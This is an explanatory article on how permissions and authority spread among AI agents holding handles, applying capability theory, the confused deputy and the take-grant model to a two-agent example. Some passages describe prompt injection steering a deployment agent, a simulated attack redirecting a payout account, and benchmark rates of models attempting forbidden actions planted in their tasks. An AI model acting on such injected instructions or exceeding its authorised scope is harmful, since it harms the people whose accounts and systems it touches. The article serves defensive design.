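# How permissions spread when AI agents receive handles to other resources

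## Handles, references and access rights

Access control is the branch of computer security that covers which programs may perform which operations on which resources. It developed with the time-sharing machines of the 1960s, when many people's files and programs first shared one computer. It now also applies to AI agents. An agent is a language model together with the ordinary software that carries out the actions the model proposes. It reaches files, databases, web services and other agents through handles, which are references that let their holder operate on a resource. Some handles lead to places that contain further handles, so an agent with permission to read one folder may find in it a handle that lets it change something quite different. Designers of operating systems and programming languages studied how rights spread through such chains long before language models existed, and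 most of the vocabulary comes from them.

### The parts of an agent

The language model takes in text and puts out text, so a second piece of software, the runtime, carries out actions such as opening a file. The runtime works in a loop. It shows the model descriptions of some tools, which are functions the runtime can run, such as searching a mailbox or editing a file. It then reads the model's reply, runs the tool call that the reply proposes, adds the result to the model's text and starts again. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) compares the runtime with an operating system and lists four jobs for it: running tool calls, checking permission before actions with side effects, starting sub-agents (further agents that take on part of the task), and merging their results.

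Many tools run in separate programs called tool servers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting to them. MCP's *Architecture* (2026) describes one host application that runs several clients, which communicate with the servers.

An agent may receive any of the following from its surroundings:

- a tool binding, which is the runtime's entry connecting a tool's name with the code that performs it;
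- an open file or database connection;
- a URL;
- an access token, a string that a service accepts as proof of certain rights;
- an object identifier, such as a ticket number;
- a connection to another agent, over which it can send requests.

Handles, references and access rights differ in what they give their holder. A ticket number may be only a reference, which identifies a resource whether or not its holder has any right to it. An open database connection is a handle in the full sense, because whoever holds it can run queries. An access right, or permission, is an operation that the holder may itself perform, such as reading, writing or calling.

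The July 2026 revision of MCP removed sessions from the protocol (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). In the earlier version, the Agentic AI Foundation explains, client and server began with a handshake that set up a session lasting as long as the connection. A server that needs to keep information between calls now creates its own handle, and later calls pass that handle back as an ordinary tool argument. Because the model usually writes the tool arguments, a string that refers to something on the server can now pass through the model's text.

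### Lampson's access matrix

Suppose a software team runs two agents. Assistant A can read a folder of notes, N, and write to a ticket queue, Q. Deployment agent B, which puts new versions of the software into service, reads Q and can write a configuration, C. A small table holds all of this:

| | N (folder) | Q (ticket queue) | C (configuration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (assistant) | read | write | |
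| B (deployment agent) | | read | write |

*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) introduced the access matrix as a general model that would cover nearly all the protection schemes then in use. Each row belongs to a domain, Lampson's word for anything that can have its own access, such as a process or a user's set of programs, and each column belongs to an object, something that needs protecting. The cell where they meet lists the operations the domain may perform on the object. Domains are also objects, so one program can hold a right to call or control another.

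Lampson also gave rules for changing the cells. A domain with "owner" access to an object can add any right to that object's column. A domain with "control" over another domain can remove rights from its row. A right can also carry a copy flag, which lets the domain holding it copy the right to another domain, with or without the flag. In the table above, whether B can give A its right to write C depends on this flag. Lampson included the flag because without it a domain could not stop an undebugged subordinate from giving access away, which is much the same worry that people who run sub-agents have.

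Hardly any system stores the whole matrix, because most cells are empty and a file open to everyone would need an entry in every row. Lampson described two ways to split it up. An access control list is a column stored with its resource, so C's list has one entry, "B, write". A capability list is a row stored with its holder, so A's list has two entries, "N, read" and "Q, write". A capability is an unforgeable handle that identifies a resource and carries rights to it.

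*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that access lists and capability lists are not equivalent, because their references point in opposite directions. On paper the two hold the same information, and textbooks have often treated them as interchangeable. An access list is kept with the resource and points to the programs that may use it. Those programs therefore need another way to specify the resource they want, such as a path name, and knowing the name does not tell them what rights they have. A capability points from the holder to the resource, so it can both identify the resource and grant the right to use it.

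An access list has to name its subjects, which is easiest when they are few and change slowly, like user accounts. In 2003 Miller and colleagues knew of no access-list system that treated each running process as a separate subject, whereas capability systems routinely did. Listing only accounts is awkward for agents, because a runtime may start a dozen sub-agents and discard them minutes later. Unless somebody registers each sub-agent separately, they all act with the rights of the account that started them.

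### Ambient authority

A program also uses the rights that come with its account without choosing them. Miller and colleagues called this ambient authority, and their example is the Unix function for opening a file. The caller supplies a path but no credential, and the system allows or refuses the call based on which user the program runs as.

A coding agent's shell tool commonly runs under the developer's account. When the model writes a command containing a path, the operating system checks whether the developer may access that path. The check is the same even if the model copied the path from a web page. If the runtime instead gave the agent an open file, the agent could use only the rights attached to that file, regardless of what other paths it came across.

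Ambient authority persists because it is convenient. Nobody has to decide in advance which files a coding task will need. But the model can then use any name it picks up, from any source, with the full rights of the account.

### Seeing a tool, holding a handle, making an authorised call

A tool's description gives a model the tool's name, its purpose and the form of its arguments. This helps the model choose an action, but *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) emphasizes that it confers no right to perform one. An outsider can learn the same names and file paths without gaining any access. Conversely, a runtime can hold a live database connection that no tool description mentions.

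An agent that holds a handle can use it to reach the resource, even for a call that the user or organisation has not authorised. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent mechanisms, gives an example in which a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this permission correctly but then issues a credential for sending mail that omits the limits on recipient and content. If the agent addresses the summary to Bob instead, the mail service correctly accepts the credential and delivers the message.

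Agents with valid credentials can also exceed the quantity a user authorised. In a second case from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorises the purchase of one item, and the agent delegates the purchase to two other agents, each allowed to buy one. Both stay within their limits, and the user gets two items. A retry after a timeout can also cause a duplicate purchase if the first attempt succeeded but the confirmation was lost.

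Checking a single call may therefore require facts that the handle does not carry, such as who the recipient is, what has already been sent, and whether the user has since withdrawn the grant. Zhou and Zhang ask for a separate decision at each boundary the work crosses. For example, permission to read a document need not include permission to send it to a hosted service for processing. A runtime that allows a call just because the tool is in its list fails this demanding standard at the first step.

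### Names, bearer tokens and handles in a table

Agent software passes many references around as strings, and strings that look alike can work very differently.

A bare name, such as the path of a configuration file or the number of a ticket, identifies a resource but grants no right to it. The system decides whether a program may access the resource when the program uses the name. Copying a bare name into a log or an e-mail therefore passes on no rights, although it can still cause trouble if the recipient has ambient authority over the resource.

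A bearer token gives its rights to anyone with a copy. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2011), a doctoral thesis completed in 2006, describes a scheme of this kind for programs on different machines. When a host first sends out a reference to one of its objects, it generates a random number, too large to guess, to stand for the object. Miller calls this a Swiss number, after the bank accounts that supposedly open to anyone who knows the number. The receiving machine verifies the host's cryptographic identity before revealing the number, so an impostor cannot collect it. A person can also read the number out over the telephone, and whoever types it in gets access to the object.

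Tokens are a problem in agent systems because they are text, and an agent's text ends up in prompts, summaries, logs, tickets and long-term memory. Some older systems, such as the operating system Amoeba, used bit strings as capabilities, and Miller and colleagues point out that such strings can travel over any channel that carries data. Most capability systems avoid this by using separate operations to read data and to fetch a capability.

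Tokens can also act as ambient authority for the model that directs the client program. In *MCP 2026-07-28*, mcp.directory's third-party guide, a sample request under the July 2026 revision carries the tool's name in one header and a bearer token in another. The client program chose that token. If it attaches the same token to every request, the model chooses only the tool's name, and each request carries all the token's rights whichever tool the model names.

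When the runtime holds a handle, the program sees only a number that indexes a table it cannot edit. Unix file descriptors work like this. Descriptor 7 means the entry numbered 7 in one process's table, and knowing the number gives another process no access to that entry. Miller compares such descriptors with the entries in a capability list. The likeness is close but incomplete because, as Miller and colleagues note, a Unix process can send a descriptor to another through a socket, but an access list governs who may use the socket. An agent runtime can adopt the same design by letting the model write "handle 3" and looking up entry 3 in that agent's own table. If the model then copies "handle 3" into a ticket, the ticket's reader gains no access unless the runtime also copies the entry into the reader's table.

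A handle that an MCP server now creates is a bare name if the server checks the caller's identity on each use, but a bearer token if the server accepts it from anyone, regardless of what the documentation calls it.

### Four ways to come by a reference

Capabilities make it possible to list every way a program can get access to a resource. Miller lists four for the object-capability model, in which everything is an object, objects affect one another only by sending messages along references they hold, and a reference cannot be split into a name and a separate permission.

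A holder has a reference by *initial conditions* if it already had the reference when the analysis began. For example, an operator writes a configuration file that binds agent A to folder N and queue Q, and A starts work with references to both.

*Parenthood* means that the holder got its handle to a resource by creating it. An agent that creates a scratch database, for example, starts with the only handle to it.

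In *endowment*, the creator of a new object gives it a reference when creating it. For example, an agent that starts a sub-agent to fix a bug can give it a handle to one code repository, but only if the agent already holds such a handle.

An agent can gain access to a resource through an introduction, in which a third party sends it a reference to the resource in a message. The sender must already hold references to both the receiver and the resource, and must choose to share the reference to the resource. For example, an agent makes an introduction when it includes a file handle in a request to another agent.

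A read can also be an introduction. Miller models a call and its answer as two messages. The caller creates a small object to receive the reply and sends it with the request, and the other side uses that object to send the answer, which can contain references. So when an agent reads a folder that contains a live handle, the folder introduces the agent to whatever the handle reaches.

Miller derives from these rules the principle that "only connectivity begets connectivity". Two groups of objects with no path between them can never acquire one, and if a single object bridges them, any further connections between them depend on what that object passes on. This helps an analyst because tracing paths in a graph is far easier than predicting what programs will do.

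The principle holds only if objects have no other way to obtain references. Miller places ordinary Java and Smalltalk outside the model because both have global variables that any code can change, and these can connect two objects without an introduction. C++ fails because a program can turn an integer into a pointer. Agent runtimes have similar shared state, such as a scratch directory that every sub-agent can name or a common memory store. An analyst who leaves these off the graph will miss the paths that run through them.

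### The release example

The team's two agents make a convenient test case, the release example, once one more fact is on the table. Folder N stores a handle to configuration C, and that handle allows both reading and writing. The matrix above has no place for this, because N appears there only as a column. In a graph where resources can hold references too, the whole arrangement comes to five labelled edges:

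- A → N: read
- A → Q: write
- N → C: read and write, through the stored handle
- B → Q: read
- B → C: write

No edge runs from A to C. Can A nevertheless come to write C?

One way A could gain write access to C is through the folder N. If N held only C's path name, A would learn only the name by reading it. If the stored handle is a bearer token, A can write to C as soon as it receives the folder's text. If the handle is an entry in a table that the runtime keeps, A's access depends on whether the runtime returns the handle with all its rights, a weaker copy, or no handle when A reads the folder.

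The other path goes through the queue. A writes a ticket asking for a change to the configuration, and B reads it and makes the change with its own right to C. A's row in the matrix does not change, and the cell under C stays empty, so A has gained no permission. A may still have the authority to change the configuration, since authority covers everything an agent can bring about, including through others that act on its requests. Whether this path works depends on how B treats the tickets it reads, which the list of edges does not record.

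## What a holder may do and what it can cause

Miller defines a permission as a direct access right, which lets a program invoke an object's behaviour itself. A program's authority covers the effects it can cause, either with its own permissions or by interacting with other programs that use theirs. If A can change C through the queue, that effect is part of A's authority, even though A's permissions have not changed.

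In Miller's example, Alice has permission to write to /etc/passwd, the file in which Unix lists its user accounts. Bob doesn't, but he has permission to talk to Alice, and she writes whatever text he asks for. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file without permission to do so. His authority depends on Alice's behavior as well as on both their permissions.

In the release example, A is in Bob's position and B is in Alice's, with the queue between them. The permissions are the same whether B makes the changes requested in tickets or ignores them, but A has authority over C only if B makes them.

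Specialists still argue about the words "permission" and "authority". In *Permity*, a thread on a mailing list about capabilities, Nicol (2026) suggested a single new word to cover both. Alan Karp replied with the example of a web server. Only the administrator and the server have permission to read the home page file, but the server shows it to every visitor. Someone who looked only at permissions might wrongly think the file was a safe place for secrets. Karp added that a program's authority changes when the object it calls starts to behave differently, even though the program's permission stays the same. So a team that gives B a new model or prompt may change what A can do to C without editing any access rules.

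Permission also depends on the level of description. Suppose the team presents Q as a service for requesting configuration changes. A then has permission to request a change, although at the level of the queue it may only add text. The effect on C is the same under both descriptions, which is why Miller calls permission relative to a frame of reference and authority invariant. He also finds it unclear whether the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the rights its job needs, means least permission or least authority. A has very few permissions, so it does well on the first reading, but it may have more authority than its job needs.

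### Bounds on permission and authority

In general, nobody can predict everything that a set of running programs will do. Miller therefore compares what the programs will actually do with larger sets of possibilities that an analyst can compute. The table applies his sets to the release example. It assumes that a program gains a right to an existing resource only when another program passes it a handle. It also assumes that the runtime removes the stored handle when A reads folder N, so only the queue connects A with C.

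| Set | What it contains | Does it include A writing C? |
|---|---|---|
| Current permissions (CP) | rights that programs hold now | No |
| Eventual permissions (EP) | rights that they ever come to hold | No |
| Behaviour-based bound on permissions (BP) | rights they could gain, given the known behaviour of some programs | No |
| Topology-based bound on permissions (TP) | rights they could gain under the system's rules if every program did its worst | No |
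| Eventual authority (EA) | effects they can in fact cause | Yes, if B acts on tickets |
| Behaviour-based bound on authority (BA) | effects they could cause, given the known behaviour of some programs | Depends on what the analyst knows about B |
| Topology-based bound on authority (TA) | effects they could cause if every program did its worst | Yes |

The permission rows are all "no" because only B could pass A a handle to C, and B has no way to send anything to A. Different rules for changing permissions could change the answer. For example, if B owned C in Lampson's sense, it could add a right to A's cell directly, and TP would then include A writing C. When every permission row is "no", an analyst who checked only those rows would approve the arrangement, even though A can still cause a change to C if B acts on tickets.

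Miller orders the sets by inclusion: CP ⊆ EP ⊆ BP ⊆ TP, and EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA. Each permission set is also a subset of the matching authority set (for example, TP ⊆ TA). If A writing C is absent from TA or BA, it is also absent from EA, and the arrangement is safe. TA is easy to compute but rules out many harmless arrangements, because it is computed as if every program were hostile. Miller prefers BA as a compromise, though the analyst must know how some of the programs behave.

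That knowledge is hard to get when the program is a language model. If B were an ordinary script that accepted only a new timeout between 1 and 60 seconds, an analyst could read the script and bound A's authority. The analyst can't read a model's weights this way, but can still rely on the runtime around the model, for example on a check that rejects any other timeout. Without such checks, BA is no tighter than TA with respect to B.

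Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, turned Miller's informal terms into definitions for a small object-oriented language. Koepe (2019), in *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems*, restates them. Let σ be the state of the program at one moment, meaning the objects that exist and what their fields and variables hold. The current permissions of an object o are:

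CP(σ, o) = {o} ∪ {o′ : σ(o, f) = o′ for some field f} ∪ {o′ : o = σ(this) and σ(x) = o′ for some variable x}

An object o has permission on itself, on every object its fields refer to and, while one of its methods is running, on every object that method's variables refer to. Its eventual permissions cover every object that already exists in σ and on which o has permission in at least one state the program can reach from σ. The behavioural bound widens this to the states reached in every execution that fits a description of the program, and the outermost bound widens it to those reached in every execution the language allows.

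An object o has current authority over o′ if o could make a method call that leaves a field of o′ with a different value, using only objects from its current permissions as the target and arguments. Eventual authority is again the union of current authority across all reachable states.

Because this definition counts only changes, Koepe concludes that an object can have permission without authority. For example, an object whose only method is empty may hold a reference to another object but never alter it. Miller disagrees, both in his inclusions and in the 2026 thread, where he wrote that permission never exceeds authority. The disagreement matters for read access. By the definition in Koepe, A has no authority over folder N, since reading changes nothing, and a visitor has none over Karp's web page. The narrower definition is enough for asking whether A can change C, but an analyst who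 wants to know what A can learn needs the broader one or separate rules about data flow.

### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes what Hardy called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX, and users who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. Hardy's group had also made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to (SYSX)STAT, a file in the same directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in its own directory.

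The company's billing records were also in that directory, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file for writing because of the compiler's licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy went through the obvious repairs and found fault with each:

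- The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send their output there.
- It could refuse names in SYSX, but nobody had invented that directory name when the programmers wrote the code, and some users had legitimate access to files in it.
- It could refuse the name (SYSX)BILL, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

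The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the compiler received its licence. To notice the change, someone would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. The user's rights were meant for the debugging output and the licence for the statistics, but the compiler could not specify which to use when opening a file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" to choose one. Some applications soon needed more than two hats, and other kinds of authority did not involve files. The rule for opening a file had grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors" when Hardy last wrote it down.

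The user never gained permission on the billing file, so a search for leaked permissions would have found none. In the 2026 thread, Miller described the confused deputy as one of many bugs in which a participant gets more authority than anyone intended. B could make the same mistake because it has its own right to write C and follows instructions in a ticket about what to write.

### Passing a handle with the request

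In Hardy's solution, the compiler starts with a capability for the statistics file, and the user passes it a capability for the debugging output file. The compiler writes to each file using the capability for that file and never handles a file name. A user without write access to (SYSX)BILL cannot pass the compiler a capability for that file.

The solution works only if the requester passes a handle rather than a name, and the deputy does each part of the job using only the handle supplied for that part. The compiler could meet both conditions because its programmers wrote the code that connected each handle with its purpose.

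Agents often break the first premise because their requests are text. When A writes "change the timeout in the release configuration" in a ticket, it passes only a name, and B has to find the matching resource with its own rights. The team can fix this with a queue that carries handles in a separate field, which the runtime fills from the sender's table. A's table has no handle to C, so A could not attach one, and B would have no handle to use for the request. This fix does not work for e-mails and web pages, because their authors have no table in the runtime.

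The second premise is harder to secure. Suppose A asks B to edit a test configuration and gives it a handle to that configuration, while B still holds its own handle to C, the live configuration. The model in B reads the ticket and proposes a call that names one of the two handles. If the ticket states, perhaps in text copied from a stranger's e-mail, that the change belongs in the live configuration, the model may choose C. Capabilities prevent B from forging a third handle, but both of these handles are genuine, and capabilities do not determine which one B uses.

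A runtime could enforce the premise by starting a fresh sub-agent for each ticket and giving it only the handles attached to that ticket. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a similar limit for chains of delegation, under which an agent has only the rights that every member of the chain holds. If the runtime treats A's ticket as a delegation, B may use only the rights it shares with A. They share none, since A reads N and writes Q while B reads Q and writes C.

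That would protect C, but it would also make B useless as a service, because people build deputies to do things that the requester may not do directly. Hardy's compiler, too, needed to write statistics that its users had no right to touch. If a deputy must keep a right of its own while reading other people's text, something other than the set of handles has to determine when it may use that right. *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026) similarly notes that when a policy depends on which request caused an action, two runs with exactly the same capabilities can call for different decisions.

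### An audit of three agent frameworks

Many agents use one set of powerful tools and let the model choose the argument values for each call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) examined the public source code of three products that support this: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. The audit looked for a fixed check that examines these values after the model proposes a call and before the tool runs, and that refuses the call by default.

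LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all restrict which tools a model can use, but none makes that further check by default. LangChain looks up the tool by the name the model gave, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. Developers can attach callbacks, but a callback's return value does not reliably block the call. LlamaIndex follows similar steps, and developers can add human approval in either framework. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and works with restricted keys, but within those limits it forwards the amount, customer and other values the model supplied. Mellafe Zuvic did not test live services, and Stripe's servers may apply checks that the public code does not show.

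Mellafe Zuvic calls the restriction on tools "capability gating", although a capability here is only an entry in a list of available tools. A demonstration with a simulated shop shows the difference. A fixed model output, assumed to be compromised, contained a request to change the shop's payout account to acct_ATTACKER_999. The value was a well-formed account name, so LangChain's normal code ran the tool and changed the account. This repeats the compiler's mistake, since the application uses its own permissions to act on a name supplied by the text.

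The paper also presents a remedy, ScopeGate, which sits between the model and the tools. It refuses a call if the operator has not listed the tool or the value of a restricted argument, or if a payment exceeds a ceiling. For some actions it also requires a key that identifies repeated requests. It blocked the change to the attacker's account, all 48 prepared attempts to bypass ScopeGate, and all 29 unauthorised calls that an attacking model made over 40 rounds. The prepared attempts had earlier exposed a bug that let the special value "not a number" past the payment ceiling. The lists must come from somewhere the model cannot influence, because an injected instruction that can alter the call might otherwise alter the list.

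Mellafe Zuvic takes the figures for how often models propose such calls from a companion benchmark of 27 models, in which planted text presented a forbidden action as a necessary step in the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the action at a mean rate of 0.603, and fifteen flagship models at 0.189. Individual rates ranged from gpt-4o-mini, which attempted it every time, to gemini-3.1-pro-preview, which never did, and both groups included models with high rates.

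These attempts took place in a sandbox, where no real money or secrets could leave, so they do not measure how often attackers succeed against working systems. The comparison of the two groups has no paired confidence interval. A single independent researcher produced the audit, the remedy and its tests. The finding about defaults relies less than the rates do on trust in that researcher, because anyone can check it by reading the code.

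### Allowed calls with an effect nobody granted

A check on argument values examines one call at a time. Suppose a customer's e-mail asks for error reports to go to a new address, and someone pastes the e-mail into folder N. A reads the folder and mentions the request in a ticket. B reads the ticket and writes the address into C. The matrix allows each of these four calls, but together they let the customer change the team's configuration, which nobody decided to allow.

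*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), which reviews 116 papers, lists harm from combinations of authorised actions as one way attacks on agents differ from attacks on a model that only answers prompts. Hardy's compiler shows that this kind of harm is older than agents, but the compiler ran the same steps for everyone, while an agent combines actions in new ways as it works.

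Common policy engines miss such combinations because, as Tallam points out, they decide each request separately, without a record of earlier ones, and usually consider only the latest caller. When B asks to write C, the engine looks up B's right and allows the call. It has no information that the address came from a customer through A. Tallam proposes recording the session and the whole chain of delegation, so that an agent that had read confidential material could lose the right to send messages outside. He argues for the design's guarantees but does not formally prove them, and he has tested the core of the policy engine but not a complete system with live agents.

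Access reviews can also overlook approval rights. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) calls it gatekeeping when an agent has no access to a resource but can approve access for somebody else. Suppose B deploys only tickets marked "approved", and A's right to write Q lets it set that mark. A then controls whether a change to C goes ahead, even though A's cell under C is empty.

Parisel proposes finding such links before the agents run, by drawing a graph of influence between them. Two agents meet if one can write a resource that the other can read, or if they can communicate directly. The method then scores how far apart their resources are in the organisation. The distance between two different resources is 2^−(2D+1), where D is the depth of the smallest unit containing both, multiplied by a sensitivity factor from 1 to 2. Before this weighting, two resources are 1/2 apart if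 the smallest unit containing both is the whole organisation, and 1/8 apart if it is a top-level department. For agents that meet through a shared resource, the score is the greatest distance between any resource the first can write and any resource the second can read. The graph includes a link if the score reaches a threshold the organisation chooses.

The release example shows a weakness in this score. A can write only Q and B can read only Q, so the score is the distance from Q to itself, which is zero. The calculation does not include B's right to write C, so any threshold above zero removes the link from A to B, however sensitive C may be. Parisel intends the zero and leaves the shared resource to local controls. If the team replaced the queue with a direct connection, the method would compare all the rights of both agents and the score would rise above zero. To catch paths like the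 one through Q, an organisation would have to set the threshold to zero, and would then see a link for every shared resource. Parisel stresses that even then a link marks possible exposure and does not show that one agent can command another.

*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) works backwards from a protected change to find the smallest groups of participants that can cause it. If the change is to C, B is one such group by itself because it has the right to write to C. A is another only if it can cause the change without needing anyone else's decision. A would qualify if B were a script that applied every ticket, but if B can refuse, A's tickets are not enough because the change also depends on B's decision.

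A language model fits this division badly. B may refuse most bad tickets, but the text A sends also influences its decision. To treat B's refusal as an independent safeguard, the team would need evidence that A cannot get past it by changing a ticket's wording. If the runtime checks configuration values against a permitted list that no ticket can alter, it will reject any value not on the list, however the ticket is worded.

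## How rights spread from one holder to another

If B passes A a handle to configuration C, A gains its own permission and can keep changing C without B. The safety question is whether a given holder could ever gain a given right. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every possible set of rules. A year later, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder published the take-grant model, whose rules are simple enough that a fast algorithm can always answer it. The algorithm's answer is Miller's topology-based bound on permissions (TP), because it allows for worst-case behavior by every program.

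### Take, grant, create and remove

The take-grant model describes a system as a graph. Its vertices are either subjects, such as users, processes or agents, which can act, or passive objects, such as files. An edge from x to y is labeled with the rights that x holds over y. Besides ordinary rights such as read (r) and write (w), the model has two special rights, take (t) and grant (g). Holding take over a vertex lets a subject copy the rights that vertex holds, and holding grant over a vertex lets a subject give it copies of the subject's own rights.

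*Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) gives the four rules that change the graph. In each rule below, x is a subject, α and β are sets of rights, and α is a subset of β wherever both appear.

| Rule | Edges needed | Change to the graph | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take | x → y: t, and y → z: β | adds x → z: α | x copies rights to z out of y |
| Grant | x → y: g, and x → z: β | adds y → z: α | x gives y rights to z that x holds |
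| Create | none | adds a new vertex n and x → n: α | x makes a new subject or object and picks its own rights over it |
| Remove | x → y: β | deletes α from β | x gives up rights over y |

Taking or granting a right copies it, so the original holder keeps it. In Miller's terms, granting a right is introduction, creating a vertex is parenthood, and creating a vertex and then granting it a right is endowment. None of the rules can produce a right to an existing resource from nothing, so anyone who ends up with write access to C has a copy of a right that somebody held at the start.

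### Reading a folder that holds a handle

In the release example, A and B are subjects, and the folder N, the queue Q and the configuration C are objects. The edge from N to C is labelled r and w to represent the stored handle. The rights A can gain depend on how the analyst labels the edge from A to N.

Suppose that reading N hands over the live handles stored there. A → N then carries t as well as r, and the derivation takes one step:

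1. A takes (w to C) from N.

If reading returns only data, the edge A → N carries only r, and no edge in the graph carries t or g. A can create any number of new objects, but it cannot take anything from N or B, and B cannot grant anything to A, so no sequence of rules gives A the right to write to C.

The edge's label has to match what the runtime does, not the tool's name. If N stores a bearer token, the edge needs a t even if the tool that reads the folder is named "read_file". If the runtime returns a weaker copy of each handle, the edge needs a weaker version of take.

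### Passing a right against the arrow

Suppose a supervising agent y can copy handles out of the table of its worker x, so y → x carries t. The supervisor also holds a right α to some resource z. It has no grant right over x, so rights seem able to move only from the worker to the supervisor. The lecture slides for UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) show how the two can nevertheless send α the other way:

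1. x creates a new object v, with t and g over it.
2. y takes (g to v) from x.
3. y grants (α to z) to v.
4. x takes (α to z) from v.

The worker makes the new object, which serves as a drop box. The supervisor gets the right to put things in it, and the worker takes them out.

Rights can also move backwards along a grant edge. If a parent can give handles to a sub-agent but cannot read the sub-agent's table, the parent can create a box and give the sub-agent the grant right (g) over it. The sub-agent then puts a right in the box, and the parent takes it out. Bishop (1988) concludes in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* that neither the direction of the edge nor the choice between take (t) and g affects what two cooperating subjects can share.

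This affects one of the repairs for the confused deputy, a queue that carries handles in a separate field. With that queue, A can attach handles to a ticket (A → Q: g) and B can collect them (B → Q: t). The team means handles to go only from A to B. But if B cooperates, A can obtain write access to C even when reading N returns only data:

1. A creates a new object v, with t and g over it.
2. A grants (g to v) to Q.
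3. B takes (g to v) from Q.
4. B grants (w to C) to v.
5. A takes (w to C) from v.

With the plain text queue, A could at most persuade B to change C. The improved queue lets B give away the handle itself. The team can keep the repair if the runtime refuses to attach any handle that would let its receiver deposit handles. Lampson's copy flag would also help, since B could not do step 4 if its right to C lacked the flag. Take-grant has no such flag, and a subject with g over a vertex may pass that vertex any right it holds.

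### The can-share theorem

Snyder writes can·share(α, p, q, G₀) for the statement that some sequence of the four rules, starting from graph G₀, gives p the rights α over q. If every vertex is a subject, this is true exactly when two conditions hold:

- One or more vertices already hold rights over q that together make up α.
- A path of edges carrying t or g, pointing in any direction, joins p to each of those vertices.

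Objects complicate matters because they cannot make drop boxes or do anything else. For example, if two agents both hold t over a folder and have no other connection, neither can put anything there for the other to find. If both hold only g over it, each can put handles in but neither can get them out. The general theorem therefore needs four more terms:

- An *island* is a largest possible group of subjects joined by t or g edges in any direction. Any right that one member holds can reach all the others.
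- An *initial span* from x to y is a chain of t edges leading away from the subject x, followed by one g edge into y. It lets x give rights to y.
- A *terminal span* from x to y is a chain of t edges leading from the subject x to y. It lets x acquire the rights that y holds.
- A *bridge* joins two subjects through objects. Either all its edges carry t and point the same way, or t edges lead inwards from both ends to a single g edge, which may point either way.

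For a single right α, can·share is true if p already has α over q. Otherwise it is true exactly when all of the following hold:

- Some vertex s has α over q.
- Some subject p′ either is p or initially spans to p.
- Some subject s′ either is s or terminally spans to s.
- A series of islands, each joined to the next by a bridge, leads from p′ to s′.

In the release example with the improved queue, A and B are each an island of one subject. The path from A through Q to B is a bridge because A has a g edge to Q and B has a t edge to Q. B holds w over C, so A can get w over C. With the plain queue and a folder that returns only data, the graph has no bridges and no spans beyond a single subject, so A cannot get w over C.

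A program can run this test in time proportional to the number of vertices and edges. It needs only the starting graph, even though the rules let subjects create new vertices without limit. Bishop's proof shows that, before any rights move, a newly created group of vertices is connected to the original graph by a single edge, so it cannot connect two parts that were separate. A runtime that follows these rules could start ten thousand sub-agents without changing the test's result for the resources it began with.

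The test covers only rights. Bishop uses separate rules for information, which can reach an agent that never gains the right to read its source.

### The general safety question

Few real systems follow the take-grant rules exactly. Some let only the owner share a file, and others require a manager's approval. Harrison and colleagues therefore let the designer write the rules as commands that change an access matrix. A command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, carries out a fixed list of operations. Each operation enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, a command for lending a file might check that the lender's cell contains "own" and then enter "read" in the borrower's cell.

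A command *leaks* a right if it adds the right to a cell that did not contain it. A starting matrix is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Because this definition also counts intended transfers, such as an owner lending a file, Harrison and colleagues advise deleting reliable subjects from the matrix before testing whether it is safe. Otherwise the matrix will usually be judged unsafe simply because an owner could give away its own rights.

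Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found another problem with the 1976 definition of a leak. Suppose an operator withdraws A's right to read N each evening and restores it each morning. Under that definition, each restoration is a leak because the matrix cell was empty just before. Tripunitara and Li think Harrison and colleagues more likely meant to count only rights missing from the starting matrix, so restoring a right that A had at the start would not be a leak. They show that the safety question is undecidable under both readings.

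Harrison and colleagues prove undecidability by making the matrix imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite set of states. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. The imitation works as follows:

- Each tape cell that the machine has visited becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next, which keeps the cells in order, and the last one holds a right called "end" over itself.
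- If a cell contains the symbol X, its subject holds a right named X over itself.
- The subject at the head's position also holds a right over itself named after the machine's current state.
- Each move becomes a command. Suppose the machine is in state q and reads X, and its instructions are to write Y, move right and enter state p. The command checks that subject s holds q and X over itself and owns s′. It then replaces X with Y, deletes q, and gives s′ the right p over itself.
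- If the head moves past the last subject, a similar command creates a new one.

At most one command can run at any time, so the matrix follows the machine step by step. The right named after the final state appears exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm for the safety question would therefore decide whether the machine reaches that state, which is impossible. Harrison and colleagues also construct a single fixed set of commands that imitates a machine able to run any other. No algorithm can determine which starting matrices are safe under those commands.

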